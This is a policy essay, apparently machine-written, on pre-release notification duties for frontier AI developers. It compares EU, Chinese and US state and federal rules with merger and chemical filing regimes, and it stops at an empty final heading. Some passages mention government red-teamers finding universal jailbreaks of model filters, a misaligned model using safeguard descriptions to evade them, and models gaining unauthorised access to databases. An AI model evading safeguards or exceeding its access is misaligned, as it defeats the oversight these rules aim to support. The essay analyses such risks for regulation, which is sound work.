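# Government notification requirements for frontier AI models before deployment

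## What a notification requirement is and the case for having one

A notification requirement for frontier AI legally requires the developer of a very capable AI model to file specified information with a government by a set time, normally before release. It does not by itself make release depend on the government's consent. Governments have used such requirements for decades, most prominently for large company mergers and new chemicals. They began applying them to AI only in 2023, and most of the details are still in dispute.

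### Models, compute and deployment

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing to build and can be used in many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models at a given time. Its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. A law therefore needs a measure for identifying frontier models rather than a fixed list, and the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

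Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 operations and that of GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many. Several governments set their threshold at 10^26. Compute is a stand-in for dangerous capability, which is what regulators care about. Developers plan their compute in advance, but they often discover a capability only after training, or even after release.

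Deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff or systems, for example to write the company's code or run its experiments. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider access than customers get, and some comply with any request. Their paper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, limits the term "internal deployment" to systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which is more useful to a regulator. It includes internal use of publicly available models, since a model on public sale may also be doing sensitive research work inside the company.

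### Notification and its neighbours

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, was a fairly pure case of notification because it required companies to provide information but left them to decide whether to release a model. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

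Five other arrangements are easy to confuse with this, partly because one law often combines several of them.

Public disclosure makes information available to everyone. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, an approach that *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes as transparency meant to generate evidence. Registration lets a government know that a developer exists but gives it little information about any particular model. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register by January 1, 2027, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

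In voluntary testing, a developer gives officials access to a model but is free to refuse. OpenAI agreed to such testing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). The executive order behind the arrangement gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). Incident reporting starts only after something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

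A licensing requirement forbids an activity until the government approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which developers could not release a frontier model until they had run experiments showing that it met a regulator's conditions for deployment. If the agency does not respond, a developer can still release a model under a notification requirement, but not under a licensing requirement.

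### The six parts of a rule

Whoever drafts a notification rule, for AI or for anything else, has to settle six things:

1. Who must file. The rule picks out developers and models, usually by a threshold such as training compute or revenue.
2. What event triggers the duty. It could be the start of a training run, the first internal use, or the release.
3. What the developer files, from a one-page notice to full test results.
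4. When the filing falls due, and whether a waiting period follows during which the developer may not go ahead.
5. What the agency may do: ask questions, run its own tests, delay the release, or nothing at all. This part also fixes the default outcome, meaning what happens if the agency says nothing before its deadline.
6. What penalty follows a failure to file.

A notification rule can be strong in one respect and very weak in another. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, is strong on content because it would let regulators demand code, data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper note that it would be enforced only when a model is released externally, and that officials would already have to know which company to ask.

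### The argument for notice

The best-known American statement of the case is the California report's "trust but verify". Because developers understand their own technology better than anyone else does, Bommasani and colleagues argue, policy should draw on their expertise but also ensure that someone independent can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, adds a reason to begin with disclosure. It produces evidence while policymakers decide what else to do, when acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed.

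Both works defend disclosure backed by checking, which is broader than a duty to notify a government. For notification in particular, the argument needs four premises:

1. Developers know things about their models that governments do not.
2. Some of those things matter for public safety.
3. Learning them before release is worth more than learning them afterwards, above all where nobody can undo the release.
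4. A government that knows them can do something useful.

### Is publication enough?

It is hard to dispute that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) lists what they tend to understand better than downstream users: how they ran their evaluations, where their internal capability thresholds lie, how performance scales, and which signs point to catastrophic risk. Belfield writes that, until recently, governments learned of a new cutting-edge model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them earlier. Kolt and colleagues cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models at all, as an example of the result. The gap is widest for models deployed only internally, because they don't generate the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that public products do.

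Developers already publish a good deal about their models, and officials can read it. In its April 2025 documentation for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour publication over private filing, because journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm and government resources are limited.

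This objection gets a lot right, but publication leaves three gaps. First, it is incomplete. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California report cites, gave major developers average scores of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce them, though those figures predate SB 53 and the gap may have narrowed. Second, publication tends to come with the model's release, which is too late for advance warning. Third, some facts shouldn't be public. Charnock and colleagues give the examples of a new training run well before release and the division of computing power between internal and public models. They propose publishing summaries and sending the details to regulators or trusted third parties. A filing that repeats a published document helps only by giving the government the information earlier.

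### Leaks and theft

Evidence has grown that some of this knowledge bears on public safety. The California report cited a test on which o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues could cite models that had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Experts have disagreed widely about how likely the worst outcomes are, but the claim requires only that a developer will sometimes hold a test result that a security agency would want to see.

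But the same result may interest an attacker, because a report on which safeguards fail, and how, is close to a set of instructions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early argument for giving regulators more visibility, treated protection from adversaries as critical to any reporting scheme. Charnock and colleagues add a less familiar risk, that a misaligned model could use a description of its safeguards to get around them.

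The risk from a leak depends largely on what the filing contains. An agency doesn't need the weights or a working exploit to learn that a model exists, what it scored on a test of hacking skill and when the company plans to release it. The leak objection is therefore much stronger against a bill that lets officials demand weights than against one that asks for a summary. States could also share sensitive reports more safely. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they use an existing platform for financial regulators. Bommasani and colleagues say that companies can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. The risk depends mostly on that condition, which is a reason to keep filings short. Distrust of the agency is a better argument against a long form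 than against a short one.

### Early warning and the pull towards licensing

The value of notifying the government before a release depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, restrict it or add safeguards within days. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people have already downloaded, so notice after release comes too late to affect who has the model. This is not an argument against open weights, which also benefit research and competition. For risks from internal deployment, even notice before release may come too late, since the company may have been using the model for months.

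But early knowledge is worth more only if someone can act on it early, and the most obvious way to act is to stop the release. Critics conclude that notification requirements tend to become approval requirements. They can cite supporters of strict regulation such as Belfield, who sets out a path on which companies first notify the government of a training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. On the same path, companies start by sharing test results, and this develops into a decision on whether to authorise deployment. In the United States, a Hoover Institution paper notes that the June 2026 order expressly says it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet by late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, was reporting doubts about whether the review was truly voluntary.

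Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (a short version of Guha, Lawrence and colleagues' 2024 law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*) warns that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing before release, which could take years to establish, and that it may entrench a handful of rich companies. Even *Certified Safe*, which argues for approval, acknowledges that the regulator may be unable to specify attainable and comprehensive conditions, though it considers none of the difficulties it lists insurmountable.

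Early notice can be useful to a government even if it has no power to block a release, however. A government that learns a few weeks ahead that a new model is much better at hacking can warn the operators of vulnerable systems or ask the developer for one more test. A statute can also say that the release proceeds if the government doesn't respond. A later legislature could change that statute, so the critics may turn out to be right that notification leads to licensing. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who thinks licensing is a mistake, but early warning would be just as valuable. Better information could also weaken the case for licensing by showing that developers' existing precautions are adequate.

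### Whether anyone will read the filings

The weakest premise in the case for notification is that a government can act usefully on what it learns. Kolt and colleagues say that a recipient agency needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They call this combination a "muscle" that governments have yet to grow. New York is still at an early stage. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office in September 2026, a little over three months before the registration deadline (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

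One reply is that there won't be many notifications to read. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. But there could be more releases than training runs, because one run can yield several models and each model can have several updates.

A better reply is that government testers have already helped companies improve their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to unreleased versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs. The testers found ways through, including "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a benefit of transparency, and it is good evidence that a competent agency can make a model safer.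 But the testers found those flaws through hands-on access, which the companies gave by choice, and not by reading a form. A filing can tell the testers that a model is coming and where to look first.

The usefulness of a notification requirement depends heavily on verifying what companies report, and verification has lagged. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, complained that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either the California or the New York law. California's governor has since ordered agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, in September 2026, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).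 Two months later, *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that a state research centre would check companies' work instead of taking their word for it. A duty to file gives such offices something to check, but it doesn't give them the staff or legal power to act on what they find.

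## What AI laws already require developers to report before release

Most laws that cover frontier models require developers to publish something by the day of release, but few require them to tell a government anything sooner. The European Union and China require earlier notice, in very different ways. Three American states take the same approach as each other, with officials relying mostly on what developers publish online. The only American rule that required early notice to the government lapsed in January 2025.

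### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute has "systemic risk", which roughly means it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 52 requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*).

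The second trigger makes the notice early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, the law firm's online copy of the Act's explanatory text, justifies the rule on the grounds that training a large model takes a lot of planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance. A developer will therefore usually know that a model is going to cross the line before it has finished training it, and the Commission could hear of the model months before the public does.

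A provider's notice to the European Commission only has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. For the compute threshold, that is little more than an estimate of the number of operations. The notice doesn't have to include test results, and there may not be any at that stage. The provider can also include arguments that its model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk, according to the summary on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The notice is confidential, but the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies this way.

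If a company fails to notify the European Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate it after finding out. It can also designate models below the threshold because of their test results, number of users or the tools they can operate, according to its questions and answers on general-purpose models. According to the same document, the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A model used only inside the company that developed it may therefore fall outside the rules.

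Companies give a fuller account later, under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the standard way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to send two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The first is a framework for managing severe risks in general, which a new signatory must finalize at least two weeks before its model goes on the market. The second is a Model Report, which describes the particular model and how the company built it, sets out the risk assessment and safeguards, includes any reports from outside evaluators, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, and publishes at most a summary of the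 report.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it submits a shorter interim report immediately. The EU's early notice contains almost nothing about danger, and the detailed report can arrive three weeks after release, a delay that matters most for models with published weights.

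The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require providers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, Article 52 has no waiting period, so a company can go ahead if the Commission doesn't reply to its notice.

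### China

China also requires some providers to notify its internet regulator before releasing a service to the public, although the rules have a different purpose. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

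The rules allow companies to submit the algorithm filing up to ten working days after a service starts, but in practice the regulator runs a separate filing process for large models, which companies complete before launch, starting with the provincial office. The company assesses itself against a national technical standard. It has to check its training data and test the model's answers to a bank of questions on 31 kinds of risk. Content that violates "core socialist values" is the first group on the list, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights.

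Companies submit these materials privately, and the regulator publishes the names of the services it has accepted, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024. The process is in effect a licence, because a service cannot launch without acceptance, even if the regulator simply does not respond. It is also the clearest case of a government receiving detailed information about a model before release, though most of that information concerns what a chatbot might say and much less concerns weapons or hacking. The Measures exempt organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they too do not cover internal deployment.

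### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The three laws share much of their text and rely on the same few documents.

The most visible requirement is the transparency report. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish one on its website "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For smaller developers, the report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers.

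Large frontier developers, which the laws distinguish by revenue, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons, crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model evading control. A company can meet the whole requirement with a system card, which major developers already publish with a new model.

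The developer posts this report publicly instead of sending it to a government office, and officials can look it up. Because the report may be published "concurrently" with deployment, a company can comply by posting it in the same minute as it releases the model. Under both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger the duty to publish. That exception is sensible, because otherwise early safety testing would require early publication, but it means that outside testers may know about a model for weeks before the state does.

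Developers may also redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the three laws requires them to send the unredacted text to the state when they publish the report.

Large developers must send the states a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. It is normally due every three months. A developer can propose a different schedule, which needs the agency's agreement in New York and Illinois. In California, the developer only has to specify a reasonable schedule and tell the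 office in writing.

These summaries are the closest the states come to learning about a model early, since a company often uses a model in-house before selling it. But the laws require summaries only of whatever assessments exist, and none requires a summary to name the model, give its test scores or mention a planned release. An official might work out from a summary that a new model is coming, but the laws don't ensure this.

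New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement, which California doesn't. From the start of 2027, a large frontier developer will need an up-to-date statement on file before it can build, release or run a frontier model in either state. This is the earliest of all the filings because it must be in place before development. It contains almost no technical information, only the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. A statement lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois, unless the ownership of a model or the information in the statement changes first. New York can charge a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement, or about $365,000 a year, which is small for companies with revenues of more than $500 million.

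The penalties for failing to publish are larger. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Its penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the consequences for a smaller developer that never published its seven items are unclear.

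### What New York removed and Illinois added

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a large developer, before deployment, to send a redacted copy of its safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original article with one that closely follows California's law.

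CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, reports that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. For instance, early versions of RAISE and, briefly, SB 53 required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement from both.

Illinois then restored a version of it when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Act makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Once a year, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. Nobody has to test the model again, so CSIS and Morrison Foerster are a little generous in describing this as outside scrutiny of models. The audits and the duty to have a safety framework both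 start in 2028, and the state receives a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days after the developer does. The audits won't warn anyone about a release, though they may well make developers more honest in later filings.

### The federal reporting rule that lapsed

For about a year, the United States required AI developers to give the government advance notice. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report on their current and planned training runs, model weights, red-team results and security measures, as well as any very large computing clusters. The duty began 90 days after the order and was ongoing, so it didn't depend on a release.

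In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter whether they had done any covered training or planned to do so in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The filings would have been confidential.

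President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the proposed rule never became final. Critics had doubted from the start that a statute for mobilising industry could authorise ongoing AI reporting, but no court ever ruled on the question. The compute threshold that determines which models Illinois's law covers mirrors the order's, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and California and New York use the same number. None of the three states kept the order's requirement that developers tell the government about these models in advance.

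### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal to restore a federal duty is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with sponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

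The bill's central filing is the states' transparency report with few changes. Every frontier developer would have to publish one "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The bill changes who receives the redacted parts. A developer that redacts anything would have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This improves on the state laws, because companies are most likely to redact the details that a security agency would want. But the bill sets no deadline for sending the copy, and it doesn't require one from a company that redacts nothing.

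The bill differs more clearly from the state laws in how it treats confidential deployments. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations, for reasons of security or national security, could delay the public report until a wider release, but would have to give the report to the Under Secretary by the day the confidential deployment starts. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, which CSIS credits with reviving the White House's interest in safety, might be such a case if the customers were under confidentiality obligations. The government would then have a full report while the public had none. It would receive the report before general release, but not before the first outside use.

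The bill would also require large frontier developers to register. Starting a year after enactment, they could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without having a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would contain the same information as those in New York and Illinois, but the penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The bill requires a summary of "an assessment", while the state laws require a summary of "any assessment", so the bill's wording reads more like a duty to carry one out. The Under Secretary would have to review each of these reports, whereas the state laws require officials to review only incident reports.

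The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would assess their safety practices continuously and report to the Under Secretary and the company simultaneously at least twice a year. These assessments would cover internal use as well as releases, so they might reveal an unreleased model, but their timing would depend on the assessor's judgement of risk, not on release dates. The bill also includes emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks.

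If it passed, the bill would largely replace the state system. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, describes the preemption clause as aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. State attorneys general would lose their own filings but could opt in to receive federal incident and internal-risk reports.

In September, the FRONTIER Act was still pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction, according to LegiScan's legislative tracker entry *US HB9925* (2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Even after a committee vote, the bill would have been far from passage. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)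 reported that, as of September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Compliance so far

There is little evidence yet of how well these laws work. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. In California, compliance with SB 53's transparency report requirement is probably high, but most of that shouldn't be credited to the law, because large developers already published system cards before it required anything. Outsiders can't tell whether developers submit the confidential summaries or whether the summaries are any good.

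Official figures won't soon show whether developers are filing on time. California's first annual report is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. The laws require these reports to include anonymised, aggregated information about safety incidents, but not a count of late or missing filings.

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The episode doesn't establish a violation, but it shows publication working roughly as its defenders hope. The group could compare two public documents and complain, which nobody outside the state government could have done with a confidential summary.

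Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta would still have to notify the Commission under Article 52 of any model that qualifies. It has not promised to deliver a Model Report, and has to show in some other way that it manages the risks.

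### Advance notice and release-day publication

The table sorts the main duties by whether a government would learn about a particular model through them before its public release. It leaves out the voluntary American review under Executive Order 14409.

| Duty | Recipient | Timing | Content | Public or confidential | Advance notice of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 notice | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will meet it | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Confidential; public list of models | Yes, possibly by months |
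| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Risk assessment, safeguards, reasons for release | Confidential; sometimes a public summary | Not guaranteed |
| China, filing and security assessment | Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch, in practice | Training data checks, tests of answers | Confidential; public list of services | Yes |
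| California, New York and Illinois, transparency report | The public | By release | Basic facts; risk summaries from large developers | Public, with redactions | No |
| California, New York and Illinois, internal-use summary | State agency | Every three months or another schedule | Summary of any risk assessment | Confidential | Only by chance |
| New York and Illinois, disclosure statement | State agency | Before developing or operating, from 2027 | Owners, addresses, contacts | Public list of developers | No |
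| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Commerce Department | Continuing; quarterly in the proposed rule | Training plans, security, red-team results | Confidential | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), transparency report | The public; Under Secretary if redacted | By deployment | Basic facts, risk assessments and results | Public, with redactions | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), confidential deployment | Under Secretary | By the start of the confidential deployment | The same report | Confidential until wider release | Yes, before general release |
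| FRONTIER Act (bill), registration | Under Secretary | Before developing or operating, a year after enactment | Owners, addresses, contacts | Public list of developers | No |

No American law now in force requires developers to give advance notice of a particular model. EU officials may therefore learn of a Californian company's next model months before California officials do, even though the company's engineers, its computers and many of its early users are in California.

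A small amendment to the state laws would turn their publication duty into a notification requirement. It would replace "before, or concurrently with" with a fixed number of days before release and name an office to receive the report, without requiring developers to write anything new. New York might not need another statute for part of this, because its law lets the new office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and lists the transmission of safety frameworks as an example. It is uncertain whether that provision covers advance notice of each release, and a developer would have good reason to contest that reading because lawmakers removed a pre-deployment filing from the same act in 2026.

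## How merger filing and chemicals registration work

A duty to notify the government a fixed number of days in advance would be new to American AI law, but companies in other fields have had one for fifty years. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires advance notice of large mergers, and the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires it for new chemicals. Both became law in 1976. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, followed in 2007 and requires far more data. The biggest difference between the three is what happens if the agency doesn't respond, and Congress has already changed that rule once for TSCA.

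### Large mergers

Whether companies must file under the HSR Act depends mainly on the value of the deal. The minimum has been $133.9 million since February 17, 2026, up from $126.4 million in 2025 (Prosek and Chadd, 2026, *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds, HSR Filing Fees*). The statute set the minimum at $50 million and adjusts it each year in line with gross national product (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), so economic growth alone doesn't bring in deals that are smaller relative to the economy. For deals up to about four times the minimum, a filing is required only if the companies are also above a certain size. Some purchases are exempt, including stakes of up to 10% that the buyer holds purely as an investment.

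The buyer and the seller each file with both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. The fee ranges from $35,000 for deals under $189.6 million to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. The statute lets the FTC decide what the form contains, but the FTC must require whatever information the agencies need to judge whether the deal may break antitrust law. How much information they need is disputed. The filings are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the agencies can use them in court.

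A waiting period then begins, lasting 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to shareholders. One of the two agencies takes the case. According to the FTC, that agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or issue a "second request", which typically demands business documents and data about the companies' products and markets. After a second request, the companies can't close the deal until they have "substantially complied" and then waited another 30 days. The agency can extend that second wait only if the companies agree or a court orders it.

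When the waiting period ends, the agency has to drop the case, settle it or ask a federal court for an injunction. If it does nothing, the companies can close the deal. The statute still lets the government challenge the deal later, so inaction isn't approval, but a late challenge is much harder. The FTC (2023) justified the waiting period by arguing that merged firms can become so integrated that nobody can restore the earlier competition.

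The maximum penalty for ignoring the requirement is $53,088 a day, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*. That is more than fifty times what New York will be able to charge an AI developer each day for having no disclosure statement on file.

### New chemicals under TSCA

Under section 5 of TSCA, anyone who intends to make or import a chemical that isn't on the official inventory must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. TSCA has no equivalent of the deal-value threshold. Foods, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides fall under other laws. According to EPA, the notice must cover the chemical's identity and structure, the amount the company plans to make, its intended use, its release into the environment, human exposure, and any existing test data on health or environmental effects.

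The law requires only existing data and sets no standard list of tests, so a company that has never tested its chemical for toxicity can still file a complete notice. EPA uses predictive models to estimate hazards and exposure, and it warns companies that it may use default values for anything they leave out. That gives a company some reason to supply real data, at least if its chemical is safer than the default values imply.

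TSCA covers every new chemical by default, so it relies heavily on exemptions. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists exemptions for some polymers, small quantities for research, test marketing, chemicals with little release or exposure, and chemicals produced in quantities of no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. Since January 2025, EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) has required manufacturers to wait for the agency's approval before using the last of these, the low-volume exemption. PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", no longer qualify for it.

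For forty years under the 1976 law, EPA didn't have to reach any conclusion about a notice, and the manufacturer could start when the review period ended unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk. EPA could propose an order restricting a chemical while it waited for more data, but the company could block the order by filing objections. EPA could then only seek a court injunction, as the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Manufacturing and processing notices* show. The old TSCA resembled the HSR Act in that respect.

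The Lautenberg Act of 2016 reversed the default. EPA must now make one of five findings on every notice before manufacture can begin:

- If the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start immediately, even if the 90 days aren't over.
- If it does present an unreasonable risk, EPA must act to protect against that risk.
- If the information is insufficient, EPA must issue an order that limits the chemical as far as necessary and may require tests.
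- If the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, and EPA lacks the information to be sure, it must issue the same kind of order.
- An order is also compulsory if the company will make the chemical in substantial quantities and it may reach people or the environment on a large scale.

A company under an order can usually start production, but only on the order's terms. EPA can extend the review from 90 days to 180. If it misses the deadline, it normally has to refund the fee, but the company still has to wait for a decision.

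TSCA was therefore a notification requirement until 2016 and has been a licensing requirement since. This is the best historical evidence for critics who expect AI notification to become licensing too, although the change took four decades and an act of Congress. Some companies and groups that commented on EPA's 2024 rule said the amendments had made little difference. EPA disagreed, because before the amendments it had no duty to review and decide every case. The commenters may be right about chemicals that EPA would have restricted anyway. But if EPA doesn't respond to a notice, the company now has to wait, whereas before 2016 it could go ahead once the review period ended.

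### Registration under REACH

REACH applies to any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year in the EU. Article 5 of the regulation is headed "No data, no market", and it forbids companies to make or sell a substance that they should have registered and haven't. REACH also covered chemicals that were already on sale, with deadlines that ran until 2018. The company sends its registration to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the data it must provide grow with the tonnage:

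- From 1 tonne, it normally covers physical properties and basic hazards, such as skin irritation, mutations in bacteria and toxicity to water fleas.
- From 10 tonnes, it adds short-term toxicity studies in mammals and fish, and a chemical safety report that assesses the risks.
- From 100 tonnes, it adds longer studies, including a 90-day toxicity study and one on effects before birth.
- From 1,000 tonnes, it adds the most demanding studies, such as effects on reproduction across generations.

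Companies can sometimes use existing results, computer models or data on similar substances instead of a new test, if they can justify it. Companies that make the same substance normally submit the data jointly and share the cost.

A company can sell a substance before completing the long animal studies, so "no data, no market" is a slight exaggeration. The company must first submit a testing proposal, which ECHA must examine before the studies begin. ECHA's initial review of a registration is only a completeness check, which by law does not cover data quality. If ECHA raises no objection within three weeks, the company can start.

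ECHA checks the quality of dossiers later, and only in a sample of cases. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check for compliance from 5% to 20%, with a deadline of 2023 for substances at 100 tonnes or more and 2027 for the rest. ECHA can order a company to supply missing information, and national authorities can investigate substances that concern them. Registration does not mean that a substance has been found safe. To restrict a substance, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk in a separate procedure.

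### Who produces the evidence

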